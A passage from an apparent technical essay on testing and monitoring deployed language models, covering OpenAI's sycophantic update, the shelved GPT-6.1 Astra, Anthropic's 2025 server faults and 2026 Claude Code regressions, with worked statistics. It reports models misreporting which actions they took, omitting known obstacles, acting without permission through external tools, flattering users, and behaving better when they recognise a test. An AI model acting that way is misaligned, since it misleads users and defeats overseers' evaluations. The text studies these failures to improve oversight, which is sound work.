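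Some of the update's changes did not work through rewards. Memory, for instance, lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user when it writes an answer. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten changes can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways. Even two changes are expensive to study properly. To learn whether changes A and B interact, a team needs four versions (with neither change, A alone, B alone and both) and computes

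$$(\text{both} - \text{A alone}) - (\text{B alone} - \text{neither})$$

This estimate contains the chance variation of four pass rates, while a simple comparison contains that of two. To detect an effect of the same size, a team therefore needs about twice as many runs of each version, and it has to run four versions instead of two. In the bank example, the simple comparison took 214 runs of each version, so this estimate would take roughly 430 runs of each, or about 1,700 in total.

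A team can decide on a release without measuring how its changes interact. It can compare the combined version with the live one and investigate the changes separately if the combined version does worse. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch. Testing the changes separately may have given the company false confidence, but the evaluation of the combined model missed the fault because it didn't measure sycophancy.

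Agents make even this final comparison harder because different organisations control their parts. Suppose a bank's prompt tells its agent to be warm and reassuring. This may be harmless until the provider releases a more agreeable model and the agent starts promising refunds that customers can't have. The bank tested its prompt only with the old model, and the provider tested the new model without the bank's prompt. Unless the bank repeats its tests whenever the model changes, customers will use the new combination before anyone has tested it.

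### The decision to overrule the testers

Before launch, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update when its metrics were good but some expert testers were uneasy. It had reasonable grounds for relying on the metrics. The testers had not identified a specific fault, and "felt slightly off" could describe an unfamiliar style that users would come to like. The testers were also few and their judgement was subjective, whereas the A/B test recorded the reactions of the product's intended users. If a vague objection from any tester could stop a launch, OpenAI would release few updates.

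OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had noticed a problem that its other evaluations and metrics missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) drew the same lesson and considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

How much weight the testers deserved depends on how often they object to good updates, and one incident can't settle that. But their warning could have been worth acting on even if it was usually a false alarm. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, and testers express unease about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. After a warning, the chance of a fault is

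$$\frac{0.05\times 0.70}{0.05\times 0.70 + 0.95\times 0.20} \approx 16\%$$

On these invented figures, the update is still probably fine, but a 16% chance of a serious fault in a service with 500 million weekly users easily justifies a few more days of testing. The good A/B result is not reassuring either. If sycophantic updates win A/B tests as often as good ones do, a win leaves the chance at 16%, and if they win more often, a win raises it. OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong, written prompts to bring it out, and measured how the old and new versions differed on those prompts before launch.

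### What OpenAI changed

The most important reform was to the safety review, which OpenAI said would formally treat behaviour (hallucination, deception, reliability and personality) as a possible reason to block a launch. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B test results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to block the update.

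OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would give more weight to spot checks. It planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model before launch and give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what is wrong, which makes their feedback more informative than a thumbs-down, but they may differ from ordinary users.

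Finally, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and to describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Such announcements matter to any company that builds on someone else's model, because it cannot retest its product after a change it doesn't know about.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to block

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. It was less honest with users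 about which actions it had and had not taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

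An A/B test that measured user approval could easily have missed the dishonesty. A customer whose bank agent falsely reports that a new card is on its way will probably give the conversation a thumbs-up. In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but in 2026 a poor result on deception helped to stop a launch. This time the researchers had test results and could compare them with a predecessor's, so the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would also act on a vaguer warning.

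By then, OpenAI had made such tests a formal part of its releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September for a model it did release, has a section on deceptive interactions with users that includes one test on coding and another on a broken search tool. OpenAI also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. An agent that oversteps its instructions can do damage inside the company before any customer has access.

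OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets requirements for each stage. Researchers keep models in isolated environments during development. Internal use requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release requires protections against both misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI calls this combination "defense in depth". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, goes further, arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

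Blocking tests still leave room for judgement about how large a decline is acceptable. OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such omissions are similar to, but milder than, the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI judged them acceptable for release.

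GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads the similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass a blocking evaluation and still misbehave with users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several ways to address this problem alongside prepared tests, including monitoring during internal use, deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and forecasts of a new model's behaviour from past conversations.

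## Anthropic's server faults of August and September 2025

A company can make an AI service worse without changing the model. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about poor answers. Anthropic started investigating late that month and found three faults in the servers and software that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes the faults in unusual technical detail.

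Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised software, so engineers have to check a change on all three.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests on long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix rolled out 4–16 September | Corrected routing |
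| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Rollback |
| Dropped token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks from 4 September | Rollback, then a new method |

### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers even though the requests were short. The answers were worse, but the postmortem doesn't explain why.

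The fault affected few requests for more than three weeks. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

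About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each message a user sends is another chance for this to happen. Even if every message had a constant, independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 messages.

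The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, and 0.8% of messages are misrouted. If the router chose a server afresh for every message, about 148 conversations would include a misrouted message, usually just one. If it never switched servers within a conversation, 8 conversations would have all 20 messages misrouted and the other 992 would have none. A few people would then get a worse model throughout while their colleagues saw nothing wrong, and their reports would contradict each other, as Anthropic's users' reports did. Keeping each conversation on one server makes a canary easier to interpret, but it also concentrates the harm in fewer conversations.

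### Stray characters

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic reported that it had rolled back software that degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The dates match this fault. Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters until 2 September, five days after the fault ended on Opus 4.1. When engineers confirm a fault in one model, they should suspect every other model that received the same change.

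Simple checks can find this kind of error because a healthy model almost never makes it. Suppose the fault puts a stray Thai character into one English answer in 1,000, and a healthy model does this in one answer in a million. A program that scans 2,300 answers has a 90% chance of finding at least one stray character if the fault is present, and only about a 0.2% chance if it is not. To detect the same fault as a drop in an 80% success rate, engineers would need at least 2.7 million graded answers per version, even if every stray character turned a success into a failure. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests won't catch the syntax errors, which need a separate check, such as parsing the code.

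OpenAI found a similar symptom that October in Codex, where the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, traced this to a different cause, a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

### The dropped token

The last of the three faults arose from an older one. When Claude picks a token, the servers keep only the most probable candidates, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the candidates, which is slow because a single model occupies tens of chips or more. On TPUs, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the leading tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones.

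In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Claude computes token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the Google compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chip, can convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that had to select the same token as most probable used differently rounded numbers. When they selected different tokens, the most probable one could be dropped.

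In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

Suppose a bank's support agent has written "We will post the card to your registered", and the model gives "address" a 95% probability, "email" 3% and "phone" 2%. If the shortcut drops "address", the agent writes "email" 60% of the time and "phone" 40%.

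The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers' small test program gave correct results on ordinary processors, so running it away from the TPUs would have missed the fault. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching problems. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault in that model. It then switched to exact top-k after finding that the exact method was no longer much slower.

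InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a complaint by the programmer Mike Hearn about "the apparent absence of unit tests", which check one small part of a program at a time. The complaint is partly justified, because a program can check on thousands of inputs that the most probable token is always kept, without judging any answer. But a test of the shortcut alone could easily have passed, because the fault depended on batch size and neighbouring operations.

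Google's experience with the compiler also suggests that more unit tests would not be enough. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report in *XLA from the Trenches* that the compiler has nearly 200,000 test cases, but silent errors still escape because operations, data shapes and settings combine in too many ways. The team now also takes operations from real workloads, runs them under many settings and compares each result with the one from the default settings. This and related methods have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. The problem extends beyond Google's chips. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), 57 of 138 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch's widely used compiler concerned wrong outputs.

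### How a fault disappears in an average

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a release. Engineers also make spot checks and deploy to small canary groups first. None of these steps caught the faults, partly because a fault that badly affects a few requests barely changes the average.

Here is an illustration with invented success rates. Suppose the right servers complete 80% of short requests and the wrong servers complete 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points, to 79.84%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the sample-size formula used for AgentAssay gives

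$$n = \frac{8.57\times(0.8\times0.2+0.7984\times0.2016)}{0.0016^2}\approx 1.07\text{ million}$$

requests for each version.

Breaking the results down by server type removes the dilution:

| Comparison | Fall in success rate | Graded requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | about 1.07 million |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | about 2,800 |
| Short requests only, wrong servers against right ones | 20 points | about 86 |

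At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, engineers would need about 10,750 live requests to collect 86 misrouted ones, a small number of requests for a service with millions of users. They would have to compare only short requests, because the long-context servers are mainly meant for long ones, which may be harder, so a lower overall success rate there could be normal.

Engineers also don't know in advance which breakdown will reveal a fault. If they make 50 comparisons, by chip, model, server type, request length and so on, they need a stricter threshold for each one. Each comparison then takes about 191 requests in each of its two groups, or 19,100 requests for all 50. That is still less than 1% of the 2.15 million that the undivided comparison takes.

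Engineers could have detected the routing fault without a grader. A short request on a long-context server is an error whatever the answer, so by counting such requests they would have seen both the start of the fault and the jump after 29 August.

### Why canaries and benchmarks missed the faults

Anthropic points out that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, a coding agent can see the error message and correct the line, and a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success. Recovery therefore further reduces the fault's measured effect. If the model recovered from three-quarters of the extra failures in the illustration, the 20-point loss would shrink to 5 points and the undivided comparison would need about 17 million requests per version. The user would still have waited through the extra steps and paid for them. Counting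 failed tool calls and repeated edits in the trajectories would reveal some of those steps. Sticky routing makes recovery harder, because the same faulty server is likely to handle the attempt to correct the mistake.

A canary can miss a fault that also affects its control. Once the routing error was in place, any later release had misrouted requests in both groups, so comparing them cancelled out the fault, just as it is meant to cancel out outside disturbances. A canary also provides little evidence about chips it doesn't run on. The stray characters and the dropped token came from TPU servers, so a canary on NVIDIA GPUs could not have revealed either.

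The change that caused most of the harm may not have looked like a release. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change it considered standard. Google has found that most incidents start with a new version of a program or a configuration change. Load-balancing changes therefore need a canary and a dated record that engineers can compare with complaints.

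### Different chips and different software

The three faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, whom InfoQ also quotes, wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth slower development and a worse customer experience.

Running a model on different chips need not change its accuracy much. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the same open models on NVIDIA and AMD chips with the same serving software. For seven models at temperature zero, overall accuracy differed between the two chips by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points. Another model did 2 to 3 points better on the NVIDIA chips, but Roig suspects that the two platforms were running different versions of the serving software.

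Changing that software can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model, chip and settings fixed and compared five programs for running models. One small reasoning model scored 61.9% on a set of mathematics problems with one program and about 78% with three of the others. Most of the gaps they found were much smaller. They attribute such gaps partly to differing default settings, which engineers can correct, and partly to speed optimisations.

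Two platforms can produce different output without either being faulty. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing only the routine that computes attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) altered the text on 39–55% of prompts. Engineers therefore have to test whether quality differs between platforms, and then find the cause. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the cause by running a trusted, slower program alongside the suspect one and looking for the first component whose results diverge by more than rounding would explain. Such comparisons can save a lot of time. One bug in the paper's collection cut a model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30% without any error message, and its developers misdiagnosed it for months.

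### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who discuss confidential matters with Claude, but they kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. A bank has the same problem with conversations about its customers' accounts.

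Engineers can do much of the diagnosis without reading conversations. They can record the server type, chip, software version and request length without the text, and a program can count stray characters without showing anyone the answer. When they do need to read conversations, they can ask users to share them. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that its engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI's overall product metrics had shown no problem, but evaluations on each type of hardware found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the company removed.

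Voluntary reports help find examples of a fault but are a poor way to estimate how common it is, because people who complain are not a random sample. They can also take a long time to lead to an explanation. Anthropic told users about the routing fault on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. By then, a bank whose agent used Sonnet 4 could have spent five weeks looking for the cause in its own prompts and tools.

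### Continuous evaluation in production

Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably, better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy, and quality evaluations that run continuously on its production systems. The continuous evaluations fill the most obvious gap, because tests before a release cannot catch a fault that a load-balancing change makes worse three weeks later, and tests on separate servers never pass through the live router.

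Continuous testing can still be slow to detect a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If engineers send 1,000 test requests a day through the router and 0.8% go to the wrong servers, only about eight tests a day will reach those servers. Even at the worst hour's rate of 16%, and with a well-known baseline, they would need about 1,400 test requests to detect the fault, which would take about a day and a half. Engineers should therefore also send the same tests directly to every type of server, and record the path of each test that goes through the router.

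Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If engineers check 50 breakdowns of the data every hour, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they will get about 60 false alarms a day and may start ignoring them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of results changes, where a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

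Cheap tests make a strict threshold practical. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token and compared the average probabilities of the candidate tokens over successive 24-hour windows. At the prices they used, this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and, with a threshold of 12 standard deviations, flagged 37 suspected changes. They suggest that providers run the test on their own production systems.

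The method detects that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. It might also have missed the dropped token, because that fault arose after the model had computed its probabilities. Probabilities recorded before the fault occurred would have looked normal.

Broader tests take longer to run. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a test suite that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models uses to check whether other companies run them correctly. It includes long mathematics answers, which expose memory errors that short tests hide, and a check of tool calls. The suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, so it is practical for a new release but not for every routing change. A provider can run quick checks continuously and start the slower ones when a quick check detects a possible problem.

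Anthropic's monitoring of its servers may have improved since. When users complained again in spring 2026, the company could immediately rule out its API and the software that runs the models as causes, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

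## Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed the default reasoning setting in Claude Code's harness, the way the harness trimmed old conversations, and a line of its system prompt. Each change made the agent worse for some users, although the models stayed the same. The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents, so a bank's agent built with the SDK could have got worse even if the bank had changed nothing.

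### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude models can reason in text before they act, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default, and it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it eliminated the occasional very long waits. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users.

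Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. One told Cherny that they hadn't known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. This is only weak evidence that they preferred it, because many people never change a default.

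Here the tests did detect the decline, and Anthropic judged it acceptable. As with the server faults of 2025, the average can understate the harm to some users. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and the agent completes 95% of them at either high or medium effort. On the hard 10%, it completes 60% at high effort and 50% at medium. The overall success rate falls by only 1 point, from 91.5% to 90.5%, but the rate for a developer who uses the agent mainly for hard tasks falls by nearly 10 points. Engineers should report results on hard tasks separately before they choose a default.

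Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and dated its reversal to 7 April. But Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the high-effort default returned that day only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used the models through an API key or a cloud service. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back in the week of 20–24 April, according to Anthropic's summary of that week's releases, after about seven weeks at the lower default.

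Medium effort can be the right choice. It is the API default for a later model, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The best balance between speed and quality depends on the model, so engineers have to retest the default for each one.

### Reasoning discarded on every turn

Whenever a user sends a message, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again. Anthropic's servers keep the results of earlier processing in a prompt cache, so they only have to process the new part. If the user is away for more than an hour, the servers drop these results and must process the whole conversation again when the user returns. Replying to 6keZbCECT2uB on Hacker News, Cherny gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, in which a single message after such a break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's limit.

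The team first gave advice on social media and added a tip in the program that suggested starting afresh. It then tried removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from the conversation, and removing reasoning "performed the best". On 26 March, Anthropic released a version meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness removed it again on every later turn of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

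Suppose the agent has produced five blocks of reasoning when the user takes a long break. The first request after the break should contain only block 5, the next should contain blocks 5 and 6, and the one after that blocks 5, 6 and 7. With the bug, the three requests contained only block 5, then only block 6, then only block 7. They still included the model's earlier edits and tool calls, but not the reasoning behind them.

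Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and some reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A prompt cache can reuse its results only up to the first change in the text, so deleting a block on every turn forced the servers to process much of the conversation again. Anthropic believes that this caused the complaints about limits, so the change, which was meant to save users tokens, probably increased some users' token usage.

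### Why Anthropic's staff did not see the fault

The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Many staff used a build for testing new features rather than the public build. A server-side experiment that ran only inside the company also made the fault harder to reproduce. Even in the public build, an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

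The fault also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Automated tests usually run in a new session without a long break, so they never reach this state. The state was common among heavy users, although Anthropic called it a "corner case". Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A staging environment that copies the live program exactly can therefore still miss a fault that depends on how people use the program.

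This fault would have been easy to test for. Engineers could have shortened the idle limit from an hour to a few seconds in a test build, left a session idle past that limit, and inspected the next three requests, because the first request after the break was correct even with the bug. They would not have needed a grader or hundreds of runs, because the harness trims conversations with deterministic code. They would have had to repeat the test for all four combinations of the display change and the internal experiment switched on or off.

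Anthropic later tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now plans to give the reviewer more repositories as context. The result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how well the reviewer would work in practice, because it concerns one known bug and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

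### A length limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

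During the investigation into users' complaints, engineers ran ablations, which means that they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. For line $i$, they compare

$$\text{harm from line } i = \text{score without line } i - \text{score with the full prompt}$$

Anthropic then used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the prompt's limit on text between tool calls on 20 April and concluded that the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A likely reason is that this text stays in the context, so shorter notes give the model less to work from in later steps.

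The earlier tests may have missed this because they had too few runs. Anthropic does not say whether the 3% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, a test would need about 3,200 runs of each version for 90% power, according to the sample-size formula used for AgentAssay. If it fell by 3% of 80%, to 77.6%, the test would need about 5,000. A team that ran each version once on each of 500 tasks would detect the 3-point fall about 31% of the time, so finding no regression would be weak evidence that the score had not fallen.

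Alternatively, the earlier tests may have left out the kind of work that the limit harmed. Anthropic's account suggests this, since the fall appeared when engineers broadened the evaluations, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also describes the original set as too narrow. However, Anthropic has not published the number of runs, so low statistical power may have contributed. More runs would address low power but not a narrow set of tests, which needs different tasks.

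A drop on one of many evaluations can also be due to chance. But a chance drop on the same evaluation is much less likely for two models, so the drops for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 make a real effect more likely. Anthropic also had little reason to wait for certainty, because the only downside of removing the line was longer replies.

Full ablation takes too many runs to use for every small change. A 40-line prompt needs 41 versions, and detecting a 3-point effect while allowing for 40 comparisons takes about 6,900 runs of each version, or roughly 285,000 in total. Engineers can save runs by removing lines in groups and then examining only the groups whose removal changes the results.

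Removing one line at a time can also miss harm from lines that overlap. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still applies. This may be relevant to Claude Code, because InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit. The user added a script to counteract them and saw better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script also countered several other behaviours, so the improvement may have had a different cause.

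### How three changes looked like one decline

The changes affected different people at different times. The table compares two users of Opus 4.6 on the Max plan. One keeps the default effort and always starts new sessions, while the other has set effort to high and often returns to old sessions.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort, new sessions | High effort, old sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning | No change |
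| 26 March–9 April | Less reasoning | Earlier reasoning discarded |
| 10–15 April | Less reasoning | Back to normal |
| 16–20 April | Less reasoning, and the length limit | The length limit |

The two users would disagree about when the trouble began, what it looked like and whether it had stopped. A third user who worked at high effort in new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Together, their complaints suggest a vague decline that comes and goes. Complaints about the other faults also continue after one is fixed, so a successful fix can look like a failure.

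Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. In April, when a user saw worse results even at high effort, Cherny (bcherny) asked for a report to check whether the problem was "within variance". Engineers can't tell this from a single session, but they could have made progress by recording every session's effort level, prompt version and longest idle period, and comparing sessions that differed in only one of these.

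According to InfoQ's summary, Stella Laurenzo, a user, audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted towards editing code sooner instead of studying it first. A fall in the ratio of reads to edits is a useful warning sign, because a program can count both without judging the quality of the code. But the audit compared different weeks, and the work may have changed between them.

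The three changes Anthropic cited explain many of the complaints, but they cannot explain everything in the audit, which reported that the amount of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the changes. Cherny (bcherny) replied that the saved transcripts no longer included the raw reasoning, which had probably distorted the analysis. He also pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model set how long it reasoned.

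Users could not have identified the causes from the release notes. Anthropic's entries for 26 March and 16 April list dozens of changes, including some to keyboard shortcuts, but omit the removal of old reasoning and the length limit. One critic quoted by InfoQ called it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old prompt. Whatever Anthropic's intention, those results no longer described the product people were using. A prompt change needs a version number and a public note like any other release, especially for companies that run the agent in automated pipelines, where nobody may notice worse work until several tasks later.

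### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic said that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build. This should reveal faults that don't appear in the internal build, but it would not have been enough to catch the memory fault, which engineers missed on the public build too. Server-side experiments can also make a staff member's session differ from a customer's when both run the same program. Some staff accounts should therefore be excluded from internal experiments, and some tests should imitate habits such as leaving a session open overnight.

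Anthropic will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue its ablations. Testing each model makes sense because the length limit was written for Opus 4.7 but also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that the coding agent reads, to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. This would have protected users of the two older models, but not users of Opus 4.7, because that model's score fell too. The evaluations will help with future prompt changes only if they cover the work those changes affect.

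Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might reduce intelligence. A soak period is the minimum time a new version must run before engineers release it more widely. The right length depends on how long a fault takes to appear. A canary of less than an hour could not have revealed the memory fault, because no session could have been idle long enough. A canary of two or three days would have included many sessions that people left overnight, although engineers would still have had to examine those sessions separately.

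A gradual rollout also helps engineers separate the effects of changes that they release together. Because the length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, comparing results from before and after 16 April mixes the effects of the limit and the model. Engineers could instead have given everyone the new model and assigned the length limit to a random half of users. With a reliable grader and about 3,200 independent sessions in each half, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

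These safeguards apply only if engineers recognise in advance that a change might reduce the model's intelligence. Lowering the effort setting was clearly such a change. Removing old reasoning was meant to save time and tokens, so engineers might have treated it as routine, as they did the load-balancing change in August 2025. A safer rule would require a gradual rollout for every change to what the model receives, whatever its purpose.

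## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

Anthropic's tests missed the memory fault in Claude Code partly because they did not reproduce how people use the program. OpenAI has tried to avoid this kind of problem with a method it calls deployment simulation, which takes test cases from real use. Engineers take conversations that people had with the current ChatGPT model, delete the model's last reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count how often the new replies are faulty. They use the counts to forecast how often the new model will misbehave once it is live, and check the forecasts after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports its successes and failures.

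### The five steps

1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate (the model awaiting release) writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the live service as the engineers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
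4. The engineers add any new kinds to their list, write a grader for each, and then freeze the graders. The share of replies that a grader marks as faulty is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the release, the same graders score the new model's real replies, and the engineers compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of fault $c$ when model $X$ answers conversations from the deployment of model $Y$. They use this rate to forecast $r_c(X)$, the rate of the same fault once $X$ is deployed.

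Freezing the graders stops anyone from adjusting them later to make a forecast look right, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a grader misses half of all invented tool results both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

A bank could replay last week's lost-card conversations in the same way. This resembles a shadow run on recorded traffic, but the candidate writes only one reply, so no later customer message has to fit it. But the method can miss faults that build up over several exchanges. Preliminary experiments with more turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates. A team that wants to test whole conversations has to simulate the customer too, as the Brazilian bank Nubank does.

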